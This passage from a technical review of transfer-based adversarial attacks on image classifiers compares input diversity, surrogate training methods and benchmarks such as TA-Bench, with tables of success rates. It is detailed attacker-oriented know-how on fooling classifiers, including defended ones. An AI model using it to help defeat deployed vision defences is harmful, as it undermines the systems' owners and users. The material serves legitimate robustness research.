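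| Training budget | Without DI | With DI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 41.2 | 54.2 | +13.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | 82.9 | −5.5 |
| 1/255 | 86.0 | 79.1 | −6.9 |
| 2/255 | 78.4 | 65.9 | −12.5 |
| 4/255 | 62.2 | 51.3 | −10.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 | 37.8 | −6.6 |

Even at the smallest adversarial training budget, DI lowered success. Without DI, that budget more than doubled success, a far larger gain here than DI gave on an ordinary surrogate.

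The turning point is less clear against a vision transformer. DI made almost no difference at training budgets of 0.5/255 and 1/255, and clearly hurt transfer only from 2/255. So when the surrogate has had only slight adversarial training, DI either doesn't help or slightly reduces transfer.

DI also lowered success with five robust surrogates that had different architectures and adversarial training methods. The drop was 4.5 to 18.7 points across all nine pairings of these surrogates with targets of a different architecture. The reversal is therefore not specific to ResNet-50 or to one way of training it.

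### Resizing does most of the harm

DI both resizes the image and shifts it, since the padding puts it in a random position. The researchers tested the two parts separately on six surrogates and three targets, using a version of DI that enlarges the image. The average success rates, in percent, were:

| Surrogates | Neither | Resizing only | Shifting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
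| Adversarially trained | 73.5 | 64.0 | 71.4 | 61.5 |

Shifting helped the standard surrogates more than resizing did, and it reduced transfer from the robust ones by only about 2 points, compared with nearly 10 for resizing. An attacker with a robust surrogate should therefore drop resizing first, though using neither worked best.

Both common versions of DI reduce transfer from these robust surrogates. The full version, which enlarges the image, lowered it by 14.2 points, and the version that shrinks the image lowered it by 9.1.

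Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail from the gradient. On a standard surrogate, much of that detail is noise. A robust surrogate's gradient has less fine detail, so the blending is more likely to damage the useful part. In support of this, switching from bilinear to bicubic interpolation, which blurs less, roughly halved the harm.

### Gradient noise and alignment

*The Scissors Effect* explains the reversal as a trade-off. Random transformations average out noise in the gradient, but they also change its direction. A simple model makes this precise. Suppose that the surrogate's gradient is a fixed signal plus random noise, that the target shares the signal, and that $\rho$ is the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. The alignment between the attack direction and the signal is then

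$$A_0=\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}},\qquad A_{\mathrm{DI}}=\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+b/\rho}},$$

without and with DI. Here $c$ is the cosine between the signal before and after resizing, and $b$ is the noise that remains after resizing and averaging, relative to the remaining signal. DI improves the alignment only if

$$\rho<\frac{c^2-b}{1-c^2}.$$

For example, with $c=0.95$ and $b=0.07$, DI helps as long as the signal is less than about 8.5 times as strong as the noise. If there is almost no noise, $A_0$ is close to 1 and $A_{\mathrm{DI}}$ is close to $c$, so DI can only hurt.

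Measurements on 15 ImageNet surrogates mostly support this account. The signal was 0.2 to 10 times as strong as the noise in the six standard surrogates, and 37 to 6,500 times as strong in eight of the nine robust ones. Averaging over 20 random transformations produced a less variable gradient than a single ordinary gradient in all six standard surrogates, but a more variable one in those eight robust surrogates. The averaging shifted the gradient by a similar amount in both groups.

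The ninth robust surrogate, trained at 8/255, does not fit this explanation. Its gradient was as noisy as a standard surrogate's, so DI should have helped, but it reduced transfer by 6.6 points. A version of the explanatory model also predicted that DI would reduce transfer from all seven new surrogates, but five of them gained 10 to 23 points.

The researchers also tested directly whether DI brings the surrogate's gradient closer to the target's. They compared only the signs of the two gradients, since the attack uses nothing else. On the original image, DI raised the cosine similarity between the signs by 0.0053 on average for a standard surrogate and lowered it by 0.0004 for three robust ones. The increase was clear for all three targets, but the decrease was clear in only two of the nine surrogate-target pairs and is far too small to explain a loss of 10 points.

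Measuring the alignment at every step of the attack worked better. In all eight pairings tested, DI raised success where it raised the average alignment over the attack and lowered success where it lowered that average. A measurement on the original image can therefore miss most of an attack technique's effect over ten steps. The relationship between alignment and success was much weaker for individual images.

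### Predicting whether an addition will help

The researchers used gradient noise to decide when to switch DI off. The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient on an image and on five copies with added random noise of up to 1/255, then averages the cosine similarity between the original gradient and each of the other five. If the average over a small batch of images is above 0.92, the attack runs without DI. Otherwise, it applies DI with probability 0.8.

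This gradient consistency is closely related to smoothness, since both describe how much the gradient changes when the image changes. On ImageNet, consistency ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 for standard surrogates and was at least 0.98 for nearly all robust ones. With the threshold fixed in advance, the rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect for all seven new ImageNet surrogates, although one effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

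The rule does less well elsewhere. It would wrongly switch DI on for the noisy surrogate trained at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the threshold falls within the range of the standard surrogates. On CIFAR-100, the rule was right for only three of seven surrogates, though DI had little effect there anyway. Over 27 cases, it was right 21 times, as often as the simpler rule of switching DI off for every adversarially trained surrogate. Attackers who trained the surrogate themselves therefore gain little from the measurement. It may be more useful for a downloaded model with an unknown history, but the researchers did not test that.

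A surrogate's transferability on its own is a poor predictor of whether DI will help. SAM and slight adversarial training both produce strong surrogates, but DI improved transfer from the SAM surrogate by 24 points at 4/255, while it either didn't improve transfer from the slightly robust surrogates or reduced it. One likely reason is that SAM smooths the loss mainly with respect to the weights and only weakly with respect to the image, so the surrogate's gradient may still contain noise that DI can remove. However, nobody has measured the gradient consistency of Gubri and colleagues' SAM surrogate.

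If this explanation is right, surrogates trained with IR or JR should benefit less from DI than SAM surrogates do, because IR and JR smooth the loss with respect to the image much more than SAM does. *The Scissors Effect* tested only adversarial training, so this remains a prediction. An attacker with such a surrogate should compare the attack with and without DI on a few other models before adopting DI.

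## Gains from training compared with gains from attack algorithms

Results from two 2023 benchmarks seem to conflict on whether a better-trained surrogate or a better attack algorithm helps more. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the surrogate mattered more, as plain PGD on a SAM+JR surrogate beat attacks with momentum and DI on a standard one. In TA-Bench, the ImageNet benchmark by Li and colleagues, a strong combination of attack techniques helped more than any training method, and two of the four training methods made that attack worse.

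### A better surrogate against momentum and input diversity

These are the success rates of untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, in percent:

| Target | Standard, PGD | Standard, momentum | SAM, PGD | SAM, momentum | SAM+JR, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 54.3 | 58.4 | 76.8 | 82.3 | 81.2 |
| VGG16 | 42.3 | 45.0 | 65.0 | 69.6 | 70.2 |
| InceptionV3 | 53.6 | 58.7 | 74.9 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
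| DenseNet121 | 70.7 | 76.7 | 87.4 | 91.7 | 91.3 |

Momentum added 3 to 6 points to the standard surrogate's success rate, while training with SAM+JR added 21 to 28. (The first column comes from separate runs, so a difference of a point or two from it means little.)

Once the attacker had a SAM surrogate, adding JR to the training raised success by 4 to 5 points, almost as much as adding momentum to the attack, which raised it by 4 to 6. Most of the advantage of training over attack algorithms in this experiment therefore comes from SAM.

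Momentum combined with DI is a stronger baseline than momentum alone. In targeted attacks on DenseNet121 at 8/255, the standard surrogate reached a success rate of 70.8% with PGD, 76.1% with momentum and 87.5% with momentum and DI. With plain PGD, the SAM surrogate reached 93.4% and the SAM+JR surrogate 97.2%.

In Gubri and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, DI on the ordinary surrogate did about as well as large-radius SAM. It came within 2 points at 4/255 and was slightly ahead at 8/255. DI seems to help more on larger images, which may be one reason why surrogate training looks so much better on CIFAR-10.

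### TA-Bench and its strong attack

TA-Bench covers more than 30 attack methods. Its ten surrogates are five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and MLP-Mixer. Adversarial examples generated on one surrogate are tested on the other nine, and the score is the average accuracy of those nine networks. Another 15 networks serve only as targets. The main experiments use 5,000 images, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 attack steps.

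Li and colleagues first searched for an attack stronger than I-FGSM, the basic attack here, by trying combinations of known techniques on all ten surrogates. The best combination has five parts:

| Part | What it does at every step |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Adds random noise of up to the full budget to each colour value |
| Patch dropping | Divides the perturbation into 16 × 16 patches and leaves out a random half of them |
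| Input diversity (DI) | Randomly resizes and pads the image |
| Translation | Shifts the image by up to 3 pixels |
| Pre-gradient momentum | Adds up past gradients, and looks ahead along the previous step's gradient before computing the next one |

The first four parts change only the copy of the image on which the surrogate computes its gradient. Li and colleagues use a single random copy per step, so the strong attack needs no more gradient computations than I-FGSM. (They abbreviate the fifth part as PI-FGSM, a name that Wang and colleagues use for an unrelated attack.)

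Some of these parts do little on their own. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, I-FGSM left the targets at 87.8% accuracy. Noise alone lowered this to 85.0% and pre-gradient momentum alone to 82.5%, while all five parts together lowered it to 35.7%. The type of momentum hardly matters. The best combinations with ordinary, Nesterov and pre-gradient momentum were within 0.04 points of one another on average. Noise, patch dropping, DI and translation appear in all ten best combinations.

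Adding more techniques did not always help. When the attack also varied image brightness, target accuracy rose from 35.7% to 42.9% with the ResNet-50 surrogate but fell from 53.0% to 44.0% with an EfficientNetV2-M surrogate. Li and colleagues suspect that too many changes at once produce images unlike any the surrogate has learned to classify. They used default settings for every technique, so a tuned combination could do better.

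### Four trained surrogates under two attacks

Li and colleagues ran both the basic and the strong attack on an untreated ResNet-50 and on ResNet-50s trained with four methods, including LGV and RFA, their name for slight adversarial training. RFA comes from *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), which showed that targeted adversarial examples transfer much better when the source network is slightly robust.

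The distribution-relevant attack (DRA) fine-tunes a trained surrogate so that its input gradients match those of the data distribution. For each class, the gradient should point towards images more typical of that class. An attack that moves against this gradient takes an image away from those on which other networks learned the class.

Bayesian fine-tuning replaces the surrogate's single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights that fit the data. The attacker gets this distribution from one fine-tuning run and draws networks from it during the attack. As with LGV, the attacker has many related surrogates without training each one separately. TA-Bench draws one network per step for both methods, so neither makes the attack longer.

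The table gives target accuracy in percent. The gains are in points, and a negative gain means that the attack became weaker.

| Surrogate | Basic attack | Strong attack | Training gain, basic attack | Training gain, strong attack | Gain from the strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 87.8 | 35.7 | – | – | 52.1 |
| RFA | 47.5 | 43.0 | 40.3 | −7.3 | 4.5 |
| DRA | 48.6 | 51.1 | 39.2 | −15.4 | −2.5 |
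| Bayesian fine-tuning | 63.4 | 27.1 | 24.4 | 8.6 | 36.3 |
| LGV | 74.8 | 31.8 | 13.0 | 3.9 | 43.0 |

The strong attack on a surrogate with no special training gained 52 points, more than any training method gained with the basic attack. RFA and DRA, the two best surrogates for the basic attack, were the two worst for the strong one, and both did worse than the surrogate with no special training. The basic attack on the RFA surrogate still left the targets at 47.5% accuracy, 12 points higher than the strong attack on the surrogate with no special training. The ranking also reversed in this way against the 15 additional targets.

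Bayesian fine-tuning combined with the strong attack gave the best result, lowering target accuracy by 60.7 points in total. Fine-tuning accounts for 24.4 of those points if it is added first, but only 8.6 if it is added after the strong attack. The attack contributes more in either order.

The gains also overlap. If they were fully additive, target accuracy would have fallen to about 12% with Bayesian fine-tuning and 19% with LGV, by the log-odds calculation. The measured accuracies were 27% and 32%. The estimates use averages over very different targets, which makes the overlap look larger than it is, as it did for SAM and DI.

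### Why two of the methods became harmful

The strong attack includes random resizing, which *The Scissors Effect* later found to hurt transfer from adversarially trained surrogates. This fits the RFA result well. The RFA surrogate may also have little gradient noise left for the attack's other random changes to average out, and those changes don't restore the gradient similarity lost in training.

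The same explanation may apply to DRA, because it also changes the surrogate's input gradients directly. LGV and Bayesian fine-tuning vary the weights, and changing the image does not replace that variety. SAM also acts on the weights, and its gain persisted when DI was added on ImageNet, so a SAM surrogate would probably keep part of its advantage under the strong attack. This is a guess, because TA-Bench did not include SAM and Zhang and colleagues did not use an attack this strong.

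Like training methods, several attack techniques that modify the loss or the gradient calculation lost their advantage. FIA, which disrupts the internal features that matter most for the surrogate's prediction, lowered target accuracy by 19 points when added to the basic attack on ResNet-50, but raised it by 2.5 points when added to the strong attack. The gain from SGM, the skip-connection technique, shrank from 15 points to 4.

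The exact gains from training are uncertain for two reasons. First, Li and colleagues took the untreated ResNet-50 from a public model library and the other surrogates from the code repositories of the four methods, so the networks may differ in more than the method under test. If the library's network was trained with strong data augmentation, for example, it would be a poor baseline and make every training method look better than it is. Second, Li and colleagues developed the Bayesian method. They tuned the settings of the competing attack techniques on 500 separate images, but used the trained surrogates without changes.

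The two benchmarks conflict less than they appear to. In TA-Bench, momentum alone gained 5 points, less than any of the four training methods gained with the basic attack. Zhang and colleagues' result also compared training against one or two attack techniques. Attack algorithms gain more than training in TA-Bench only when they combine several changes to the image. Whether SAM+JR would still outperform such a combination on CIFAR-10 is unknown.

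### Training catches up at a larger budget

At 16/255, twice the main budget, the same surrogates gave these target accuracies, in percent:

| Surrogate | Basic attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 77.0 | 15.3 |
| RFA | 15.2 | 9.7 |
| DRA | 13.4 | 14.7 |
| LGV | 52.8 | 10.9 |

Changing the surrogate's training now helps about as much as strengthening the attack. The basic attack on the RFA or DRA surrogate did slightly better than the strong attack on the untreated one. RFA no longer hurt the strong attack but improved it by almost 6 points, while DRA made almost no difference to it. Bayesian fine-tuning left the targets at 30.9% with the basic attack and was still the best choice for the strong one.

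Li and colleagues also tested a limit of 5 on the total length of the perturbation, instead of limiting each colour value. This is tighter than the 8/255 limit, which allows a length of about 12 on a 224 × 224 image. Under the tighter limit, RFA reduced transfer the most, raising target accuracy under the strong attack from 43.1% to 57.8%.

RFA made the strong attack 15 points worse at the smallest budget and 7 points worse at the middle one, but improved it at the largest. This fits the earlier finding that smoothness matters more at larger budgets. A comparison of gains from training and from attack algorithms is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the budget.

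### One architecture, three kinds of training

TA-Bench also allows an unplanned comparison of training methods, because ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B are vision transformers with the same architecture but different training. DeiT-B uses a training recipe designed to need less data, and BEiT-B was first trained to predict hidden parts of images. None of the three recipes was designed to produce a good surrogate.

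| Attack | ViT-B | DeiT-B | BEiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 90.3 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| Strong | 32.7 | 36.6 | 33.7 |
| Strong, with self-ensemble | 35.9 | 18.6 | 24.7 |

Target accuracy differed by less than one percentage point across the three surrogates with the basic attack, and by up to 4 points with the strong attack. The differences became large only with self-ensemble, an attack technique that treats each block of the transformer as a separate classifier. Self-ensemble halved target accuracy with DeiT-B as the surrogate and slightly raised it with ViT-B.

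Li and colleagues conclude that training can be crucial to transferability. Their results support the narrower claim that training can determine which attack techniques work on a surrogate. The three recipes would have seemed interchangeable if they had been compared using only the basic attack. Part of the difference may come from the targets, since each surrogate attacks the other nine networks and so has a slightly different set of targets.

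Choosing another public surrogate can also help about as much as retraining the original. With the strong attack, an untreated ViT-B scored 3 points higher than an untreated ResNet-50, close to LGV's gain of 4. DeiT-B with self-ensemble reached 18.6%, well below the 27.1% of the best specially trained ResNet-50. Li and colleagues did not apply any of the four training methods to a transformer, so it is unclear how much those methods could add.

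### Both sides in the 2026 benchmark

For their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues sorted over a hundred attacks, including many newer methods, into six categories. They tested them at 16/255 with ten steps, usually on a ResNet-50 surrogate and with momentum. Their overall score averages success over 13 models, including the ResNet-50 itself and five defended systems. No surrogate in these comparisons was a transformer, so the last column of the table below gives the average over the four vision transformers among the targets, calculated from the results for each model.

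| Method | Side | All 13 models (%) | Four transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | Baseline | 38.3 | 22.8 |
| DI | Attack | 49.6 | 40.5 |
| L2T (learned image transformations) | Attack | 76.4 | 79.6 |
| MEF (search for flat regions of the loss) | Attack | 77.5 | 81.6 |
| OPS (transformations with random perturbations) | Attack | 91.2 | 94.8 |
| LGV | Training | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Bayesian fine-tuning | Training | 74.1 | 71.0 |
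| DRA | Training | 86.4 | 82.0 |
| Adversarial weight tuning | Both | 74.4 | 74.5 |

DRA, a method from 2022, gained 48 points over momentum and did better overall than every attack-side method except OPS. In TA-Bench, DRA was the worst surrogate for the strong attack, but Wang and colleagues combined it only with momentum, and at a large budget. Under the most similar conditions in TA-Bench, the basic attack at 16/255, the order was the same as theirs, with DRA first, then Bayesian fine-tuning, then LGV.

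DRA may not combine well with OPS or L2T, despite its high score. OPS and L2T both rely on transforming the image, and TA-Bench's strong attack did slightly worse than the basic attack on the DRA surrogate, even at 16/255. Wang and colleagues did not test such combinations, and they warn that comparing scores between categories can be misleading because an attacker can use methods from more than one category.

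Bayesian fine-tuning had the highest overall score among the ensemble methods, ahead of an ordinary ensemble of four different networks (66.8%). It had a much larger lead on the four transformers, 71.0% to 54.4%. These results are useful support for TA-Bench's favourable result because they come from a different group of researchers.

Other ways of training a surrogate gained much less than DRA. Model alignment, which fine-tunes the surrogate until its predictions agree with those of a separately trained network, reached 66.1% overall. Dark surrogate models, which learn from a trained teacher on CutMix images, reached 58.3%, 20 points above momentum on an ordinary ResNet-50. CutMix reduced transfer in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The teacher may explain the difference, since the surrogate learns from its outputs instead of from mixed labels. A meta-learning method (47.0%) and a method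 for attacking compressed networks (46.8%) gained about as much as SGM (46.5%), which needs no training.

Progress on attack algorithms is just as uneven. Variance tuning, from 2021, scored 52.7%, while several later methods in the same category scored around 40% or less, close to plain momentum. The choice of a specific method matters more than whether it changes the surrogate's training or the attack algorithm.

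For targeted attacks, attack algorithms did better than surrogate training. L2T had an average success rate of 56.6%, compared with 42.2% for a surrogate trained with SAM and distillation, with its weights rescaled to imitate an ensemble, and 40.5% for Bayesian fine-tuning. None of these methods succeeded more than 3% of the time against the adversarially trained target.

### Tuning the surrogate during the attack

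Adversarial weight tuning combines surrogate training with an attack algorithm, because it changes the surrogate's weights as well as the image. During the attack, it uses the adversarial examples it is generating to adjust the weights. These adjustments are meant to make the surrogate smoother and to lead the attack to a flat maximum of the loss, where small changes to the image or the model would not undo the attack's effect.

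The method has a similar goal to SAM and the input penalties, but the attacker can start with any trained network. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, it gained 36 points over momentum, about the same as Bayesian fine-tuning and 12 fewer than DRA. It did slightly better than Bayesian fine-tuning on the four transformers. An attacker who has only a downloaded network can thus get much of the benefit of a better surrogate without a separate training run, but must repeat the tuning for every attack.

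### Cost per surrogate and cost per image

The attacker trains the surrogate once but runs the attack on every image. The computation required for each can be roughly compared by counting gradient computations, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1.28 million images for 90 epochs, a common length, takes about 115 million passes. SAM adds another 115 million, slight adversarial training with three attack steps adds about 346 million, and ten epochs of LGV add 13 million. A 100-step attack on all 5,000 of TA-Bench's images takes 500,000 passes, less than half an epoch of training.

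TA-Bench's strong attack needs no extra passes, so it is the obvious improvement to make first with an ordinary surrogate. Training competes more directly with attacks that compute several gradients at each step. If such an attack computes $k$ gradients per step for $T$ steps, it takes $(k-1)T$ more passes per image than a simple attack. A training method that adds $C$ passes then costs the same after

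$$N=\frac{C}{(k-1)T}$$

images. Variance tuning computes 20 gradients per step, which adds 1,900 passes over 100 steps. LGV's fine-tuning therefore costs as much as variance tuning on about 6,700 images, SAM as much as on about 61,000, and slight adversarial training as much as on about 182,000. With ten steps instead of 100, these numbers are ten times larger.

For a few hundred images, even a compute-heavy attack takes much less compute than training a surrogate. For a large set of images, or for repeated use, training is the better use of compute if it brings a similar gain. If someone has already published the surrogate, as with the four that Li and colleagues downloaded, the attacker does not need to train one.

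It is harder to judge how much computation many recent attacks require. Wang and colleagues point out that much of the progress comes from averaging gradients over many altered copies of the image, and they ask researchers to report the computation used, but their own tables include only success rates. Part of the lead that OPS has over DRA, for example, may therefore come from using more computation per image.

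Generative attacks do almost all their computation during training. The attacker trains a second network that turns any image into an adversarial example in a single pass. In TA-Bench, the best of these generators, trained against a ResNet-152, left the targets at 52.9% accuracy, while the strong attack on the same ResNet-152 left them at 31.1%. Because the generator works in a single pass, it also cannot use the random changes that the strong attack makes at each step. It is mainly useful to an attacker who needs a very large number of adversarial examples quickly.

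## How the choice of target models changes the result

Most of the scores compared so far are averages over several target models. The targets differ so much that adding or removing a few of them can change which surrogate, attack or training recipe ranks first.

### Results by target architecture

Li and colleagues list the results for each target when they add SGM, the skip-connection technique, to their strong attack. The table gives each target's accuracy in percent for two surrogates at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy without an attack would be 100%, because every target classified all the clean images correctly.

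| Target | Type | Surrogate: ResNet-50 | Surrogate: ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Convolutional | 2.7 | 28.3 |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 7.9 | 36.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 28.5 | 33.7 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | Convolutional | 29.4 | 37.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | – | 30.0 |
| BEiT-B | Transformer | 36.8 | 15.6 |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 47.6 | 28.8 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 47.7 | 23.3 |
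| ViT-B | Transformer | 48.3 | – |
| MLP-Mixer-B | Neither | 38.7 | 25.9 |
| Average | | 32.0 | 28.8 |

The adversarial examples made with ResNet-50 almost always fool VGG-19 but fool ViT-B only about half the time. ResNet-50 is the better surrogate against every convolutional network tested with both surrogates, and ViT-B is better against every transformer.

Li and colleagues recommend vision transformers as surrogates, and ViT-B has the better average here. But each average excludes the surrogate itself, so the two averages cover different targets. On the eight targets they share, the surrogates are nearly tied, with ViT-B leaving 28.6% accuracy and ResNet-50 leaving 29.9%. ResNet-50 would leave accuracy 27 points lower than ViT-B if VGG-19 and Inception-v3 were the only targets, while ViT-B would be ahead by more than 21 points on the three shared transformers alone. The stronger argument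 for ViT-B is that its worst result is 37.2% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for ResNet-50, which matters to an attacker who knows nothing about the target's architecture.

The type of network explains only part of the pattern. ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 are convolutional, but they resist the ResNet-50 attack far better than VGG-19 does. They are also much newer, and ConvNeXt borrows design ideas from transformers. Newer networks are usually trained with newer recipes, so the table can't separate the effects of architecture and training.

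The choice of targets also affects comparisons between attack methods. With the same ResNet-152 surrogate, GAPF, the best generative attack in TA-Bench, does almost as well as the strong attack on three older networks, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3. GAPF reduces their average accuracy to 9.3%, and the strong attack reduces it to 6.8%. The gap is much larger on the four transformers, where average accuracy is 81.2% under GAPF and 45.8% under the strong attack.

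The choice of targets also affects conclusions about how to train the surrogate. On ImageNet, Gubri and colleagues found that success declined late in training only against convolutional targets. If they had tested only vision transformers, they would have found no reason to stop training early.

### Targets trained with data augmentation

Zhang and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer best from a surrogate trained the same way as the target, using ResNet18 surrogates and VGG16 targets on CIFAR-10. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks, in percent. Each column is a target trained with a different augmentation.

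| Surrogate | CutMix target | Mixup target | Label-smoothing target | Cutout target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.5 | 69.3 | 72.3 | 76.3 |
| Same recipe as the target | 54.6 | 54.4 | 46.7 | 79.1 |
| IR | 91.8 | 90.1 | 93.5 | 92.1 |
| JR | 92.5 | 86.9 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| SAM | 96.6 | 90.4 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| SAM+IR | 93.8 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.3 |
| SAM+JR | 97.6 | 94.5 | 96.9 | 97.0 |

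When the target was trained with CutMix, Mixup or label smoothing, a surrogate trained the same way did 15 to 26 points worse than the standard surrogate. With Cutout, the matching surrogate did about 3 points better in untargeted attacks but 6 points worse in targeted ones. SAM+JR was the best surrogate against all four targets, so the attacker didn't need to know which method the defender had used.

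Augmentation did little to protect the targets either. The standard surrogate's success rates in the table are close to the 71.3% it reached against an ordinary VGG16 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, which is probably the budget here too.

These results do not fit well with the explanation based on gradient similarity. The Mixup surrogate's gradients had an average cosine of 0.160 with those of the Mixup target, compared with 0.038 for the standard surrogate, yet the Mixup surrogate transferred worse. Similarity also did not predict which targets were easier to attack. The standard surrogate's cosine was 0.141 with an ordinary VGG16, 0.056 with the CutMix target and 0.014 with the label-smoothing target, but its success rate against the last two was about the same as against VGG16 or higher.

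The high $R^2$ values in the earlier regressions are consistent with this because each regression compared different surrogates on one fixed target. The cosine measures only direction, not how far an image is from the target's decision boundary, and that distance can differ greatly between targets.

Zhang and colleagues found that Mixup and CutMix mostly made CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, which could explain why the matching Mixup surrogate failed. A loss of smoothness can't explain why the matching label-smoothing surrogate failed, because that surrogate was smoother than the standard one. It was also slightly better aligned with the label-smoothing target, yet it did 26 points worse than the standard surrogate. PGD may work badly on label-smoothed surrogates. In the earlier comparison against an ordinary VGG16, label smoothing's disadvantage shrank considerably when AutoAttack replaced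 PGD. Nobody has repeated the matching experiment with AutoAttack.

### Adversarially trained targets

Matching does help when the target is adversarially trained. Zhang and colleagues used two such VGG16 targets, with training budgets of 0.01 and 0.05, both near the bottom of the range they tried for surrogates. These are the success rates in percent:

| Surrogate | Budget 0.01, untargeted | Budget 0.05, untargeted | Budget 0.05, targeted |
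|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 51.3 | 22.5 | 4.8 |
| Same recipe as the target | 77.0 | 69.6 | 35.5 |
| IR | 91.2 | 74.0 | 31.8 |
| JR | 83.5 | 41.8 | 14.6 |
| SAM | 79.3 | 35.1 | 8.4 |
| SAM+IR | 94.0 | 80.9 | 48.4 |
| SAM+JR | 89.2 | 47.1 | 15.1 |

Against the target with the larger training budget, the matching surrogate had three times the untargeted success rate of the standard surrogate and clearly beat SAM+JR. SAM+IR, which uses no adversarial training, did even better. That makes sense if the input gradient penalty affects a surrogate much as slight adversarial training does, and the two do produce similar gradients.

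Zhang and colleagues point out that the best surrogate is always either SAM+IR or SAM+JR, whatever the target's training, but the attacker still has to choose between them. Using SAM+IR against the augmented targets loses 1 to 4 points in untargeted attacks and 4 to 13 in targeted ones, while using SAM+JR against the more robust target loses more than 33 points in either kind of attack. SAM+IR is therefore the safer choice against an unknown target at this budget. It is riskier at 4/255, because SAM and IR interfered with each other at that budget on CIFAR-10.

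Fenaux and colleagues found a similar benefit from matching when they tested the much more robust models in RobustBench. Attackers did better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. Knowing whether the target is defended therefore helps an attacker choose a surrogate, and Fenaux and colleagues conclude that revealing this alone can make a model less secure. Among defended surrogates, there was no consistent link between a model's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred.

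### Training strategy and architecture family

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* puts the difference between surrogates and targets at the centre of a theory of transfer. Suppose that the attacker draws surrogates from one distribution of models and that the target comes from another. Let $R_S(\hat x)$ and $R_T(\hat x)$ be the average attack loss of an adversarial example $\hat x$ over the two distributions, scaled from 0 to 1, where a high loss means that the attack fails. Then

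$$R_T(\hat x)=R_S(\hat x)+\big[R_T(\hat x)-R_S(\hat x)\big].$$

The attacker can reduce $R_S$ by attacking the surrogates harder, but this does nothing about the gap in brackets. The researchers bound the gap by its largest size over all adversarial examples that work well on the surrogates:

$$D=\sup_{x':\,R_S(x')\le r}\big|R_T(x')-R_S(x')\big|,\qquad R_T(\hat x)\le R_S(\hat x)+D.$$

The limit $r$ excludes images that fail on the surrogates, since the attacker would not submit them. For example, if the surrogate loss is 0.1 and $D$ is 0.3, the average loss on the targets is at most 0.4.

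In this simplest form, the bound follows directly from the definition of $D$. The attacker can't calculate $D$ without knowing the targets, but can use the bound as a guide to choosing surrogates. Versions of the bound with other measures of distance suggest that the surrogates should cover many kinds of weakness, and that the models of each kind should also differ. The full bound adds a term for sharpness, which here means how much the attack loss can rise when the adversarial image moves slightly.

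The researchers sort models into four groups by architecture (convolutional or transformer-like) and training (ordinary or adversarial). They use constant learning rates to fine-tune five networks that together cover all four groups, and save 40 versions of each, much as LGV does. Their attack, DRAP, goes through the 200 models one at a time and searches for adversarial images that still work after a small shift.

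The table gives untargeted success rates at 4/255, in percent, for DRAP and for attacks on the five original networks. One of these attacks, SIA, transforms different regions of the image in different ways.

| Target group | Number of targets | I-FGSM | SIA | DRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary training | 10 | 40.4 | 82.9 | 80.3 |
| Transformer-like, ordinary training | 7 | 13.1 | 49.2 | 42.6 |
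| Convolutional, adversarial training | 10 | 14.6 | 17.5 | 24.9 |
| Transformer-like, adversarial training | 4 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 20.2 |
| All targets | 31 | 22.2 | 45.1 | 46.2 |

DRAP has the highest average across the 31 targets, but only because 14 of them are adversarially trained. SIA leads by about 4 points on the 17 ordinary targets, and DRAP leads by about 7 on the other 14. If fewer than roughly 36% of the targets had been adversarially trained, SIA would have come first.

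DRAP's success rate is 38 points higher on convolutional networks than on transformer-like ones when the targets are ordinarily trained, but only 5 points higher when they are adversarially trained. Adversarial training lowers the success rate by 55 points on the convolutional networks and by 22 on the transformer-like ones.

The ablation described earlier suggests that adversarially trained models have different weaknesses from ordinary ones. Surrogates usually helped against the other architecture family but hardly at all against targets with the other type of training, so attacks on convolutional networks and transformers have more in common than attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained models do. Lower success alone does not show that the weaknesses differ, because adversarial training makes a network harder to fool with any perturbation.

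Models in the same architecture family can also differ widely in how easily they are fooled. SIA fooled PoolFormer-S 86.2% of the time and ViT-S only 40.2%, though the researchers put both in the transformer-like group. PoolFormer uses simple pooling instead of attention, and in this test it was as easy to fool as a typical convolutional network.

The gap between ordinary and adversarially trained targets is even larger in targeted attacks. At 16/255, SIA succeeded 62.0% of the time against ordinary convolutional targets and 0.1% against adversarially trained ones. AdaEA, which adjusts the weight of each surrogate during the attack, reached 34.6% against the ordinary targets but 13.3% against the adversarially trained ones, almost the same as DRAP's 13.4%. All three attacks had two adversarially trained networks among their surrogates, so including such networks is not enough if the attack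 uses them poorly.

### The defender's training settings

Two targets with the same architecture can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are, even without a special defence. Zimmer and Karame changed only the settings of ordinary training and found that the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size all affected vulnerability. In the weight-decay experiment described earlier, target accuracy under attack varied by almost as much as the gap between VGG-19 and ViT-B in the first table.

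Three of the settings are related through the noise in SGD's steps. A common approximation is

$$\text{noise}\propto\frac{\eta}{B(1-\mu)},$$

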